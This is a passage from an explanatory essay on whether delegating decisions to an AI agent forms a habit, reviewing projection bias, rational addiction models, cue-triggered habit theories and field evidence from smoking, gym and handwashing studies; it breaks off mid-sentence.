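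According to the British Psychological Society, the patients also made a mistake, predicting that their mood would have been much better if they had never been ill. Projection bias could explain both errors. Healthy people would be imagining how dialysis feels at first, while patients would be imagining the relief of being healthy now, forgetting that they would have got used to health too. So adapting to a situation does not seem to make people good at judging the alternative, and the manager may have the same problem in January.

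### Are the ratings misleading?

Patients might use the scale differently from healthy people. Someone on dialysis could call her life a 0.8 because she is comparing it with the lives of other patients, or with her despair just after the diagnosis. In that case healthy people might have predicted her experience correctly, and the two groups would only be using numbers differently. Loewenstein and colleagues admit that this is a serious problem for all such studies, but they give several reasons to doubt that it explains the whole gap:

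- Baron and others made the scale more precise, which should have narrowed the gap, and it widened.
- Ubel and others asked healthy people to think carefully about how they adapt to change, and their predictions moved closer to the patients' ratings.
- Cohn asked people how often paraplegics and lottery winners would be in a good mood one month and one year after the event. Those who knew such a person predicted substantial adaptation, and those who did not predicted very little.

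The second result is less convincing than the others because asking about adaptation may hint at the answer the researcher wants. The third is harder to attribute to how people use rating scales, since everyone was estimating time spent in a particular mood.

The gap could also come from the *focusing illusion*, the tendency to exaggerate the importance of whatever one is thinking about. A healthy person who hears "dialysis" thinks about the machine and not the rest of the week. If this caused the gap, drawing people's attention to the rest of life should raise their estimates. Ubel and others tried this in several ways, and the estimates fell.

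Psychologists have also disputed whether errors in *affective forecasting*, or predicting one's own emotions, come from the way researchers ask the questions. Levine and others argued in 2012 that they largely do, and Wilson and Gilbert defended the original findings in 2013. A study by Gilbert and others, described by Loewenstein and colleagues, illustrates the concern. Assistant professors at the University of Texas predicted the immediate effect of being refused a permanent post quite accurately, but expected it to last longer than former colleagues reported. Both groups could be right, because a professor who imagines the refusal may answer how she will feel *about it*, while a former colleague, asked years later about his happiness, answers how he feels in general.

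This objection and the one about scales apply only to ratings, not to the snack and mug experiments, which recorded what people chose and what prices they accepted. Those experiments give good reason to believe that projection bias exists, though not that it explains every gap between healthy people's ratings and patients'.

### When people get the direction wrong

Loewenstein and colleagues wrote in 2003 that projection bias fitted nearly all the evidence they knew of, with traffic noise as a possible exception. People who move next to a busy road seem to expect to get used to the noise, but they tend to become more irritated by it. The model of projection bias can't produce that mistake with any value of α between 0 and 1.

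In other studies, people overestimated how much their tastes would change, which is the opposite of projection bias. Read and van Leeuwen cite work by Kahneman and Snell in which people greatly overestimated how quickly they would tire of the same music or food. In another experiment, people expected to want a more varied selection of snacks than they later did.

These results may apply to delegation, which resembles repeated consumption in some ways. Suppose the manager expects to grow bored with approving the agent's schedules and to want the job back by Christmas. If the boredom doesn't come, she will delegate for longer than she planned. An observer might attribute this to projection bias, when in fact she overestimated how much her tastes would change.

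### How much applies to delegation?

The snack, mug and transcription experiments recorded choices, but the tastes they studied change within minutes or hours. The illness studies cover months or years, but they measured well-being rather than choices. A dialysis patient whose mood has fully recovered may still want a transplant. Likewise, the manager's plan for January depends on how much she values deciding compared with delegating, which happiness ratings do not measure. Experiments on gym visits and social media are closer to her case because they study habits people form through their own choices.

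Unlike kidney disease, delegation is a choice, which may also matter. In the manager's example, only someone with an α above about 0.57 would hand over the work voluntarily. If real choices work like that, people who take up an AI agent will on average be more biased than the population they come from. An average taken from office workers who happened to be at their desks would then understate their bias. But many people will delegate for good reasons unrelated to bias, which would weaken this effect.

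Familiarity probably matters as well. People have been hungry thousands of times and still mispredict it, so experience doesn't eliminate the bias. But the estimated bias was smaller for hunger than for owning a mug, where feedback is rarer. Few people have yet spent months delegating to an AI and then gone back, so α may be large for delegation, although two experiments with different measures can't establish a pattern. People might also draw the wrong lesson from trying the agent. Kaufmann discusses work by Haggag and others, who found that consumers partly credit a product with feelings that came from their own state when they used it. A manager who first tries the agent in her worst week may credit it with relief that any extra help would have given her.

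Delegation is usually reversible, which could slow habit formation. Loewenstein and colleagues note that people adapt less when they are unsure whether a situation is permanent or are often reminded of how things were before. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed colostomy patients for six months and found that those with a permanent colostomy adapted, while those whose colostomy might be reversed did not. Gilbert and Ebert had photography students pick prints to keep, and those who could change their minds liked their prints less. Most students nonetheless wanted that option and did not expect it to affect how much they liked the prints. If delegation works the same way, the manager will get used to the agent slowly while she thinks of the arrangement as temporary, and faster once she stops expecting to take the work back.

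## Could getting used to delegation be a rational choice?

People sometimes know that they are forming a habit and decide that it is worth having. If the manager is one of them, leaving the work with the agent in January is not a mistake, because she planned it in October. Economists call this *rational addiction*, a model in which people fully foresee their habits and take this into account when choosing whether to form them. The best-known version comes from Becker and Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). They meant it to apply to work, music, television and religion as well as to cigarettes, alcohol and heroin.

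Becker and Murphy call a person rational if she follows a consistent plan to get the most satisfaction over her lifetime, even if she cares very little about the future. They call her potentially addicted to something if using more of it now leads her to use more of it later. Psychologists usually mean something narrower by addiction. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected risks of AI, describes a proposed "Generative AI Addiction Syndrome" in which people use AI compulsively and their thinking, emotions and social lives suffer. The manager could be addicted in Becker and Murphy's sense without having any of those symptoms.

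### The full price of a habit

As in the model of projection bias, a person's past use adds up to a stock that fades at a rate γ. Becker and Murphy call a habit harmful if a larger stock makes her worse off or lowers her earnings, as with heavy drinking, and beneficial if it does the opposite, as with jogging. Delegation could be either. The manager's habit was harmful in the original example and beneficial in the version where she stopped missing the work.

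Someone who looks ahead responds to the *full price* of using a product, which is its market price plus the value of any future harm, or minus the value of any future benefit. She will use a harmful product less than she would if she considered only its immediate appeal, and she may take up a beneficial one before she enjoys it. Impatient people give less weight to future harms and benefits. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why drug addicts tend to live for the present while joggers tend to plan ahead.

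For a habit to grow, past use has to make present use more attractive. That isn't sufficient, because a forward-looking person also notices that the full price rises as the stock builds up. In Becker and Murphy's model, past use increases present use only if

*(σ + 2γ) × k > m.*

Here k is how much a larger stock raises the value of a little more use, σ (sigma) is the person's impatience, and m is how quickly further additions to the stock become more harmful (or less beneficial). Economists call this condition adjacent complementarity. If each week with the agent makes the next week's delegation more tempting, k is positive. But if the manager expects each further week to do more damage than the last, m is large, and she may cut back even as the temptation grows. Impatience and fast-fading habits both make delegation more likely to grow because they make future damage count for less.

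### The critical stock

Suppose a manager delegates 40 percent of her decisions, and this adds just enough to her habit each week to replace what fades. She then has no reason to change, and economists call this a steady state. If the habit is weak, the steady state is stable, and a manager who starts at 50 percent will drift back to 40. If the habit is strong enough, the steady state is unstable, so a manager who starts at 41 percent will delegate more and more, while one who starts at 39 percent will delegate less and less until she stops. The amount of accumulated habit at the unstable steady state is called a *critical stock*, and delegation grows once the habit exceeds it.

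Becker and Murphy argue that this is why people tend to use highly addictive products either heavily or hardly at all. Cigarettes and cocaine fit this pattern, but alcohol fits it less well, presumably because many drinkers do not find it addictive.

A temporary event can push someone past the critical stock for good. Becker and Murphy's example is a soldier who starts using heroin under the stress of fighting in Vietnam. Without the war he would have ended up abstaining, but he comes home with a large enough stock to continue. (Most veterans who had become addicted did stop after they returned, though many did not.)

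A busy quarter could have the same effect on the manager, even if she predicts her tastes perfectly. Suppose that, in the earlier numerical example, only four ordinary periods follow the busy quarter. Resuming control is then worthwhile only if her habit stock is below about 0.85. After two periods of delegation it would be 0.75, so she would take the work back, but after three it would be 0.88, and she would be right to keep delegating.

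People tend to give up strong habits abruptly, and Becker and Murphy show that a rational person would do the same. When a habit is very strong, heavy use today is worthwhile only if heavy use follows, and the same is true of abstinence, so moderate use fits neither plan. Someone whose stock of past use falls just below the critical level therefore stops at once, accepting a painful period in exchange for a larger gain later. If delegation is such a habit, a manager who decides to resume control should take back all her hiring on one day rather than one vacancy at a time.

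Failed attempts to quit can also fit the theory. Becker and Murphy suggest that a rational smoker may try a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging, looking for a less unpleasant way to stop. Later economists added random shocks to the stock, and *Stochastic Control of Addiction with State-Dependent Jump Relapse* (2026) explains that even a perfect planner can then relapse.

### Delegating with open eyes

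In the original numerical example, a manager who predicted her tastes accurately would have kept control. But small changes to the example would lead her to delegate in October and never resume, knowing all along that she would not:

- **The agent improves.** If its progress takes 1 off the value of deciding in the first ordinary period, 2 off in the second and so on, keeping control is worth −5 in total and resuming in January is worth −15.5. Leaving the work with the agent throughout is worth 0.
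- **The task is dull.** If she values deciding at only 1 per ordinary period before any habit forms, and not 4, keeping control is worth −14 and resuming is worth −12.5.
- **The horizon is short.** If she leaves the job after one ordinary period, keeping control is worth −4 and resuming is worth −5.4.

The first case is probably the most important for AI. A manager who expects next year's agent to be so good that she will use it anyway has little reason this year to preserve her taste for making decisions herself. Becker and Murphy argue that, in general, present and future use reinforce each other, so anything that raises expected future use also raises use now. Therefore, if delegation is habit-forming, a manager who expects to take her work back in January should delegate less in the autumn than one who does not.

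Becker and Murphy make a similar argument about the short horizon of old age. They point out that a person with ten years to live who does not discount the future will behave roughly like someone who discounts it by a tenth each year. For the manager, the relevant horizon may be the time until her next promotion.

The closest models of AI use track a person's skill, whereas Becker and Murphy's stock can also change her tastes. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) builds on a model by Caosun and Aral in which a worker gains skill by practising without AI and loses it by delegating work to AI. A decision-maker who foresees this chooses how much AI the worker should use. The paper sets the discount rate at 0.33 for a manager with a three-year evaluation horizon and at 0.10 for the worker. The manager therefore cares less about skill the worker will need later, so some skill loss could be rational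 for the firm but irrational for the worker.

The equations in *The Capability Transfer* also imply that losing skill immediately makes AI more attractive only if skill adds less to output when the worker uses AI than when she works alone. If good judgment is most valuable for directing the AI, a worker who loses it will get less out of delegating.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that can build its workers' skills by keeping them involved. When workers are less capable than the AI, involving them slows the work now but raises their skill later. As the AI fails less often, workers get less practice at coping without it, so the firm has to involve them more to preserve the same skill. A rational firm might decide that preserving that skill no longer justifies the slower work.

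None of these papers establishes that real people foresee how delegation will affect them. Economists have tested for this kind of foresight mostly in studies of smoking.

### Do smokers look ahead?

Becker and Murphy cite the response to the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. By one estimate, the report had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34 percent eleven years later. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 also fell by more than a third, although the harm to them was decades away. This is good evidence that smokers do not completely ignore the future, but smoking may also have become less fashionable.

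A more exact test comes from an equation for how much a forward-looking person will use. Suppose for simplicity that a habit lasts one period, so that today's stock is yesterday's use. Let c(t) be use in period t, p(t) the price, and satisfaction net of cost

*a c(t) − ½ b c(t)² + k c(t) c(t − 1) − h c(t − 1) − p(t) c(t).*

The numbers a and b describe the product's ordinary appeal, k is again the pull of the habit, and h is the harm that yesterday's use does today. A little more use today changes today's satisfaction by a − b c(t) + k c(t − 1) − p(t). It also changes tomorrow's by k c(t + 1) − h, which a forward-looking person multiplies by a discount factor β (beta). On her best plan the two effects add up to zero, so

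*c(t) = [a − βh − p(t) + k c(t − 1) + βk c(t + 1)] / b.*

Past use appears in this equation for any habit, foreseen or not, but future use appears only if the person looks ahead, because β is zero for someone who ignores the future. The future term therefore tests whether people foresee the habit. If people smoke less today because they expect to smoke less next year, they must be taking the habit into account.

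*An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (Becker, Grossman and Murphy, 1994) applied the test to US states from 1955 to 1985. It used next year's price rather than next year's smoking, because many things affect smoking in both years, and found that people smoked less when the price was about to rise. The long-run response to a price change was almost twice the short-run response, as expected if the habit takes time to adjust.

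In *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, Gruber and Köszegi (2001) raised several problems with this result. Smokers could rarely have known next year's price, since states had enacted only 8 of 160 tax changes as much as a year ahead. The data also recorded sales rather than smoking, and people may stock up before a price rise without smoking more. Most seriously, if a state's taxes rise slowly over the years while its smoking declines for other reasons, next year's tax will appear to reduce this year's smoking. When Gruber and Köszegi used taxes in place of prices and allowed each state its own trend, the effect changed sign.

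Gruber and Köszegi proposed a better test, using the months after a state announced a tax increase but before it took effect. Cigarette sales rose in those months. In California, which announced a 25-cent increase in November 1988, sales jumped from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December, then fell to about 6 when the tax took effect. To measure smoking itself, they used birth records, which include how much each mother smokes. Mothers smoked less once a tax increase had been announced, and the effect was still about 80 percent as large after allowing for state trends.

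This is fairly convincing evidence of foresight, though new mothers are an unusual group with special reasons to cut down. It does not show that smokers are rational in Becker and Murphy's full sense, because Gruber and Köszegi's model, in which smokers foresee their habit but have present bias, predicted much the same response to announced taxes. Their data couldn't separate the two models, but the choice between them matters because the optimal tax was at least a dollar a pack higher under present bias.

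The test cannot rule out projection bias either. Combining the equation above with Loewenstein and colleagues' formula multiplies the future term by 1 − α, where c(t + 1) is now the use a person *plans*. At an α of 0.7, the future term would be three-tenths as large, and it disappears only at an α of 1. So a drop in smoking before a tax increase refutes the claim that people ignore their habits, but a smoker who badly underestimates her habit would also cut down.

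### The milk problem

Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the standard test for rational addiction to Canadian data on foods that nobody considers addictive. Milk, eggs and oranges all appeared rationally addictive, and milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes. In simulations, they found that the test tends to give such false positives when consumption changes slowly from year to year, or when demand has even a small influence on prices. They concluded that researchers often cannot use such data to distinguish rational addiction from mere persistence.

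Dragone and Raggi (2020), in *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, defend the theory and attribute the paradox to the equation used to test it. Future consumption is hard to use in a regression because it depends on many of the same things as present consumption. They rewrote the model so that present consumption depends on past consumption and on present and future prices. With the same Canadian data, only cigarettes then passed the test. A higher price next year was associated with less smoking this year, while the results for milk, eggs and oranges were not statistically different from zero.

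That helps, but less than it first seems. The estimated effect of next year's price was larger for milk (0.285) than for cigarettes (0.140), though in the opposite direction. Milk failed the test because its estimate was too imprecise. The new test also uses annual national figures and relies on buyers anticipating next year's price, which was one of Gruber and Köszegi's objections to the original study. Their own study is more persuasive because it used announced taxes and monthly data on smoking.

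A similar test might work for AI. Suppose the manager's firm announces in October that each department will pay much more for the agent from April. If she foresees her habit, she should delegate less during the autumn, even though the agent is still cheap. But she might also have the agent write the summer's schedules before the price goes up, and this stockpiling could hide the effect. Researchers would have to record when she needed each decision as well as when the agent made it. Experiments that announce future incentives to randomly chosen people avoid some of these difficulties.

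### Surprise and regret

Asking people what they expect to do could better distinguish the theories. In Becker and Murphy's model, a person may change her plan when she learns something about the world. The manager might intend to resume control in January but then leave the work with the agent because a new version is much better. But if the agent, the job and her skill are all as she expected, she will do what she planned, without being surprised by her own reluctance. She would also see no point in paying for a penalty that forces her to resume, since she trusts her later self to make the right choice.

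Smokers do not fit this description well. Gruber and Köszegi cite a survey of American high school seniors who smoked, 56 percent of whom said they would not be smoking five years later. Only 31 percent had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, expecting to stop made almost no difference, since 74 percent of those who expected to stop were still smoking, compared with 72 percent of those who expected to continue. Some smokers also make bets with friends or tear up a dollar bill for each cigarette over their limit. These devices make smoking less attractive without making it any easier to stop, so Becker and Murphy's planner would have no reason to use them.

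Orphanides and Zervos (1995), in *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret*, showed that a rational person can regret a habit. In their theory, an addictive product harms some people more than others. A person is unsure at first which kind she is, and she revises her belief correctly as she uses the product. By the time she discovers that she is prone to addiction, she may already be addicted. Orphanides and Zervos conclude that the addiction-prone people most at risk are those who believe that "it could not happen to them".

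The same could happen to the manager. Suppose again that four ordinary periods follow the busy quarter, and that she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that delegation will change her tastes as in the original example and a 70 percent chance that it won't change them. Keeping control is worth 8. If she delegates and her tastes don't change, she resumes the work in January and ends up with 16. If they do change, she will wish in January that she had kept the work, but resuming it will no longer be worthwhile, and she ends up with 0. Delegating is therefore worth 0.7 × 16 = 11.2 on average, which is more than 8, so she is right to delegate.

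Surprise alone therefore does not prove that a person made an error. If a hundred managers took this gamble with accurate beliefs, about thirty would regret it. If sixty regretted it, their beliefs must have been too optimistic. Orphanides and Zervos's theory allows for this because it lets people start with any beliefs, so the theory is hard to refute with a single handover.

A second handover would help us distinguish rational habit formation from projection bias. Someone who has learned how prone she is to the habit should predict her reluctance correctly the next time, whereas someone with projection bias may keep making the same mistake, as people do with hunger. Gruber and Kőszegi raise a similar doubt about smokers. The average American smoker in the early 1990s tried to quit every eight and a half months, and more than half of serious attempts failed within a week. It seems implausible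 that people would need so many failures to learn how hard quitting is.

The two theories also differ in what the manager would expect in January. If she has learned about her habit in the way Orphanides and Zervos describe, she knows that deciding would become pleasant again, but too late to make up for the unpleasant start. If she has strong projection bias, she does not expect it to become pleasant at all.

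## What if the habit runs on cues and not on preferences?

Projection bias and rational addiction both assume that the manager compares deciding with delegating, even if she does it badly. But people also repeat actions without comparing anything. By January, the agent's "Draft schedule" button has been at the top of her calendar every Monday for three months, and she may click it before she has thought about who should write the schedule. This would be a *cue-triggered habit*, behaviour set off by a familiar situation without a fresh comparison of costs and benefits. She could then keep delegating even though she likes deciding as much as ever, and moving the button might do more to get her deciding again than improving her forecasts would.

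### Cues that change what someone wants

Laibson (2001), in *A Cue-Theory of Consumption*, kept the comparison but made it depend on the surroundings. Psychologists had found that if a cue repeatedly accompanies a product, the cue itself eventually makes people value consuming the product more. To apply his model to the manager, let a be 1 if she delegates and 0 if she decides. Let x be the strength of the cue, which grows as she delegates in its presence. Her utility when she faces the cue is

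*u(a − λx) + (1 − a) × η.*

Here η (eta) is the value of deciding for herself, and λ (lambda) sets how strongly the cue affects her. The cue lowers the input to u by λx, and delegating raises it by 1. Economists usually assume that u is steeper at low levels, so the increase from delegating is worth more when the cue is stronger. The cue therefore makes delegating more attractive compared with deciding for herself, but it leaves her worse off whichever she chooses, as the smell of smoke might for someone who has just quit smoking.

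With λ = 1, η = 9 and u(z) = 10z − 5z², the value of deciding relative to delegating is 4 − 10x, as in the earlier example. But this now holds only when the cue is present, so her actual preference changes with her surroundings. At her desk in January, with x at 0.94, she prefers delegating by 5.4. On a train, away from her calendar, she prefers deciding by 4.

A manager who understands this will try to control her surroundings. When the button is in view, her better option gives her a utility of only 0.6, while deciding with it out of view would give her 9. She would give up as much as 8.4 in utility per period to have the button removed. Laibson's model likewise predicts that people will make sacrifices to manage cues and will sometimes avoid temptation altogether.

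The craving in this model fits cigarettes better than office software. Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues (2023) object, in the supplementary materials to *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?*, that the cue for an everyday habit is typically neither pleasant nor unpleasant. For example, few managers would find it unpleasant to see a scheduling button they had decided not to press.

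### Doing what one does not want

In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) allowed people to act against their preferences. They assumed that addicts often use by mistake, that past use makes them more sensitive to the cues that trigger these mistakes, and that they know this and try to manage it. In their model, a cue can put a person into a "hot" mode, in which she uses the product regardless of her preferences. In an earlier draft, *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* (2002), they explained that cues change how the brain represents the decision without changing the underlying preferences.

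Suppose that the manager still values deciding at 4 in every ordinary period, but that seeing the button triggers delegation in 60 percent of periods. Over six periods she loses 6 × 0.6 × 4 = 14.4 on average. If hiding the button cut the chance to 10 percent, she would lose only 2.4, so hiding it is worth up to 12 to her. (These figures hold the chances fixed, whereas in Bernheim and Rangel's model they depend on past use.)

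This manager could have predicted her tastes perfectly in October, but she would have been wrong about her behaviour unless she also knew how sensitive she would become to the button. Researchers who ask people to predict only their tastes or only their behaviour could therefore miss the error.

People often fail to do what they say they want, like the smokers who expected to quit and did not. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021) note in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* that social media use also held steady, even though quitting it was a popular resolution for 2017. They attribute much of this failure to habit, but present bias or underestimating one's craving would produce the same pattern.

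In *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005), Bernheim and Rangel describe use as sometimes rational and sometimes a mistake triggered by a cue. The manager might likewise delegate deliberately in a bad week and by reflex in a quiet one, and her usage record would look the same in both.

### Autopilot

In Camerer, Landry and Webb's *neural autopilot* model, a cue produces a habit when the reward for the behaviour has become reliable, with no need for craving or a hot mode (Camerer and Li, 2021, *Neural autopilot and context-sensitivity of habits*). Thinking takes effort, and people gain little from re-evaluating a choice that always brings the same result.

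The model measures reliability by how far rewards differ from what the person expected, whether they are better or worse. Suppose the agent's schedule works (a reward of 1) with probability p and otherwise fails (a reward of 0), and the manager has learned to expect p. Her average surprise is

*p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p).*

This is 0.5 for an agent that succeeds half the time and about 0.1 for one that succeeds 95 percent of the time. She would stop thinking about the better agent. An agent that failed 95 percent of the time would be just as predictable, but she would presumably have dropped it while she was still comparing.

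A surprise should make her compare again. To see how long this lasts, suppose that each week she moves her expectation a fifth of the way towards the latest result, and her doubt a fifth of the way towards the size of the latest surprise. She stops comparing whenever her doubt is below 0.1. After a long run of good schedules, she expects 1 and her doubt is 0. One failed schedule then raises her doubt to 0.2, and it falls below 0.1 again only after nine good ones. So for about two months she will think each Monday about who should write the schedule. If she still likes deciding, she will take the job back during that time.

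Only errors she notices can have this effect. If the agent rejects a strong applicant whose file she never opens, she isn't surprised, and the habit continues.

An error could also lead her to delegate less because she now trusts the agent less. An unexpectedly good schedule would help separate the two explanations. If trust explains the change, the good schedule should raise her trust, and she should delegate at least as much as before. But in the autopilot model, a good surprise also interrupts the habit, so a manager who would rather decide for herself might take the job back.

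The evidence for this role of reliability is still thin. Brain-imaging work fits the general idea that the brain gives more weight to whichever decision system has recently made better recommendations. Buyalskaya and colleagues also cite experiments in which animals formed slightly stronger habits when an average of one lever press in 15 brought a reward than when one in 30 did. But by the formula above, the one-in-15 schedule is more surprising (0.12 versus 0.06), so this result seems to count against the theory.

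### Habit in psychology

Psychologists have long defined habit by its cues. In papers from 2007 and 2009 that Buyalskaya (2021) draws on in her doctoral thesis, Wendy Wood and David Neal describe habits as automatic responses cued directly by the places and preceding actions that accompanied them in the past. A person first acts to get a result, but with repetition in a stable setting, the setting begins to trigger the act by itself. Wang and Monterosso (2025) define habit similarly and add that it is insensitive to how much the person currently values the outcome.

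Neal, Wood and others (2011) illustrated this insensitivity in an experiment with stale popcorn. People who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema kept eating it there even when it was stale, but they ate less of it when they were watching in a meeting room or using their non-dominant hand. People with weaker habits ate less of the stale popcorn everywhere. However, Buyalskaya and colleagues report that laboratory researchers have had trouble reproducing such insensitivity in humans.

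Even a task as complicated as hiring can be a habit, because only part of it needs to be automatic. Benjamin Gardner, another habit researcher, distinguishes starting an action from carrying it out. He gives the example of someone who gets on her bike every morning by habit but rides it consciously. The manager could open the agent out of habit and then think hard about what to tell it.

People are also poor judges of their own habits. Buyalskaya and colleagues describe a study that tracked 27 people's phone use for two weeks and found no correlation between how often people checked their phones and their scores on a questionnaire about problem use. Across 44 studies of digital media, the correlation between self-reported and recorded use was only 0.38. A survey asking managers whether they use an agent "without thinking" would probably be unreliable too.

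### How long does a habit take to form?

The 66-day figure comes from a study by Lally and others (2010), in which volunteers repeated an eating, drinking or exercise behaviour every day for 12 weeks and rated how automatic it felt. The researchers fitted a curve that levels off to each person's ratings and calculated how many days it took to reach 95 percent of its plateau. The median was 66 days, but individuals ranged from 18 to 254, and the curve fitted well for only 39 people.

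Buyalskaya and colleagues replaced the ratings with records of 30,110 gym members and 3,124 hospital workers. For each person, they trained a model to predict the behaviour from variables such as the day of the week and the time since the last visit. They retrained it on longer and longer stretches of data and recorded when the person's predictability levelled off. Predictability differs from frequency. One member who went to the gym ten times in a month was almost perfectly predictable, while another who went nine times in the same month was barely predictable.

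In the thesis version, the median time to form a habit was 211 days for the gym and 14 shifts for handwashing. The middle half of gym members took between 85 and 597 days. These figures cover only the people whose data fitted the curve well, who were 45 percent of gym members and 33 percent of hospital workers. The published paper also reports that habits took months to form at the gym and weeks for handwashing.

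The number of repetitions doesn't explain the difference. At their average rate of attendance, gym members make roughly 38 visits in 211 days, while hospital workers wash their hands more than 300 times in 14 shifts. Buyalskaya suggests that handwashing may become predictable sooner because it is simpler, more frequent and more exposed to colleagues' disapproval. The manager hands over only about twelve schedules in her busy quarter, so scheduling may not be a habit by January. If she moves money between budgets several times a day, that could become a habit before Christmas.

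Predictable behaviour need not be automatic. Someone who goes to the gym every Tuesday because her class meets then is predictable, but she may still decide each week whether to go. In the thesis, Buyalskaya looked for a better sign of habit by testing whether unusual weather affected people less once their attendance had become predictable, and found no difference. The published paper reports that more predictable members responded less to a programme encouraging attendance. This is consistent with habit, but predictable members may also have had less reason to change.

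Some repeated behaviour does not seem to build up gradually. *How Do Habits Form?* reports a three-year experiment in which researchers randomly varied the incentives for 4,799 university employees to attend annual health screenings. Attending once raised later attendance by 32 to 36 percentage points, and attending a second time had no detectable further effect. An annual appointment is very different from clicking a button, and people may simply have learned that screening was easy. But if delegation works this way, most of the change would come with the first handover, and the gradually rising habit stock in the manager's example would be the wrong model.

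### Moving the button

The theories predict different outcomes if the firm changed the manager's surroundings. The table's first column covers the case where she has come to prefer delegating, and the other columns cover cases where she still prefers deciding, at least away from the cue.

| | Changed taste | Laibson | Bernheim and Rangel | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The button moves but is as easy to use | She delegates as before | She prefers deciding until she links the new place with delegating | She has fewer lapses | She compares, then takes the work back |
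| The agent makes a visible error | She delegates less only if her trust falls | She delegates less only if her trust falls | She may still delegate when a cue triggers her | She compares, then takes the work back |
| Someone asks her at home who should do the work | The agent | Herself, though at her desk she would choose the agent | Herself | Herself, once she thinks about it |

The last row matters to anyone who relies on what people say they want. In all three cue models, the manager can sincerely tell her firm on Sunday that she wants to write her own schedule and still open the agent on Monday.

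An outage would also remove the cue, but a long one would be a less clean test because it could also change the manager's taste for delegating. In the earlier example of projection bias, three weeks without the agent weakened that taste enough for her to keep the work. An outage of a day or two would hardly affect a taste that takes weeks to change, but it could still interrupt a routine. If she went straight back to the agent after a short outage, a changed taste would be the likelier explanation. She might also go back because the old button had returned, so the firm would learn more by restoring the agent in a different place.

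Real disruptions tend to change how easy or expensive a behavior is, as well as its cues. Psychologists' *habit discontinuity hypothesis* holds that attempts to change a habit often work best just after a change in someone's life, such as moving house. Buyalskaya and colleagues consider it an open question whether this happens because old cues disappear or because prices and opportunities change. Their example is Los Angeles County, where merging voting precincts lowered turnout. Some voters may have stayed home because they lacked the cue of their usual polling place, and others because the trip was longer.

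A firm could separate the effects of cue and effort by randomly assigning managers to three groups. The first keeps the old button, the second gets an equally quick button elsewhere, and the third keeps the old button but has to click it twice. If delegation falls in the second group but not in the third, the cue matters more than the effort. The firm should track delegation for several weeks, because an early drop may last only until managers find the new button.

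Some experiments have found that earlier AI use carries over into later use. Either cues or tastes could explain this, so the same design would be useful there. Software logs may also help. *Identifying App-Based Meditation Habits and the Associated Mental Health Benefits* reports that people who opened a meditation app at similar times on consecutive days were more likely to keep using it, even after accounting for how often and how long they had used it. At work, however, regular timing may come from the job, as with the manager, who writes schedules on Mondays because the week starts then.

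### Can a cue explain anything?

Critics can object that cue theories fit almost any behaviour after the fact, since a theorist can always say that a cue was present when the manager delegated and absent when she didn't. Buyalskaya and colleagues think economists were probably right to fear that letting tastes depend on too many circumstances would make their theories hard to refute. They describe Bernheim and Rangel's model as closer to a language for describing different patterns of addiction than to a specific theory. *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* points out that the model does not explicitly consider how addicts recover naturally, and adds a process by which use becomes less rewarding as people age.

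A theory of habit does not always improve predictions either. *Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems* compared ways of predicting whether people would brush their teeth the next day. A model that calculated the strength of each person's habit predicted this better than one based on survey answers, but no better than simple summaries of past brushing.

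Defenders of cue theories can reply that a theory is testable if researchers name the cue in advance. *A foundation for cue-triggered behavior* sets out restrictions that a person's choices and other data must jointly satisfy if a particular cue model is correct. The popcorn experiment could also have come out differently, since habitual eaters might have finished the stale popcorn whichever hand they used.

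Testing only one cue wouldn't rule out the cue explanation, though. If the button moves and the manager keeps delegating, someone could say that the real cue was Monday morning. Researchers would have to list the likely cues beforehand and vary several of them. If she got a new office, a new calendar and a different scheduling day, and still delegated as much as before from the first week, it would be hard to argue that cues were responsible.

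## Do people who foresee a habit act on what they foresee?

Moving the manager's button in January might help explain why she is still delegating, but it could not show what she knew in October. She may have foreseen the habit and accepted it, failed to foresee how much it would change her, or known it would form yet chosen as if it would not, which is called *inattention to habit formation*. Economists have tried to distinguish these possibilities in field experiments on gym visits, handwashing and social media. The social media experiment is the most informative, and it mostly found inattention.

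### Two tests

One test would be to ask the manager in October how many schedules she will write herself next spring, then count the ones she writes.

The other test is to announce an incentive in advance, like the rise in the agent's price imagined earlier. If the firm instead promised her a bonus from January for each schedule she writes herself, she would start using the agent less in the autumn only if she took her habit into account.

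| | Forecast of later behaviour | Response before the incentive begins |
|---|---|---|
| Rational habit | Correct | Full |
| Projection bias, as in the 2003 model | Underestimates the effect of the habit | Weak |
| Inattention | Correct | Weak |

Both tests are needed to distinguish among rational habits, inattention and projection bias. A correct forecast fits either rational habits or inattention, and a weak early response fits either inattention or projection bias.

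If researchers choose at random who hears the announcement, they also avoid the main problems with the smoking studies. Those who hear it certainly know about the future incentive, and a gradual decline in the habit would affect both groups equally.

### Paying people to go to the gym

Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, recruited 120 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who did not exercise regularly at a gym. They paid everyone $25 to go once, so that all the participants knew where the gym and the lockers were. They then offered half of them $100 to go twice a week for four weeks, and about 80 percent of that half did.

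Participants forecast their attendance for five later weeks, once just before the paid month and once just after it. Paying for accurate forecasts would have given participants a reason to match their visits to their forecasts. So Acland and Levy also asked what participants would pay for a coupon worth a few dollars per visit in a given week. Someone who values a $2-per-visit coupon at $6 presumably expects to go about three times.

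In the two months after the payments ended, the paid group went 0.19 times a week more than the control group, roughly double the usual rate. The difference largely disappeared after the winter break. To see whether participants had foreseen the extra visits, Acland and Levy compared how each group revised its forecasts over the month. The control group lowered its forecast for ordinary weeks by 0.42 visits, perhaps because the term had turned out busier than expected. The paid group hardly changed its forecast. Acland and Levy interpret this to mean that the paid group also became more realistic about its free time but discovered a habit it had not expected, and the two revisions cancelled out.

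In a working version of the paper, they estimated that the habit made each visit worth $2.60 more to participants, who had foreseen only $0.16 of this. That implies

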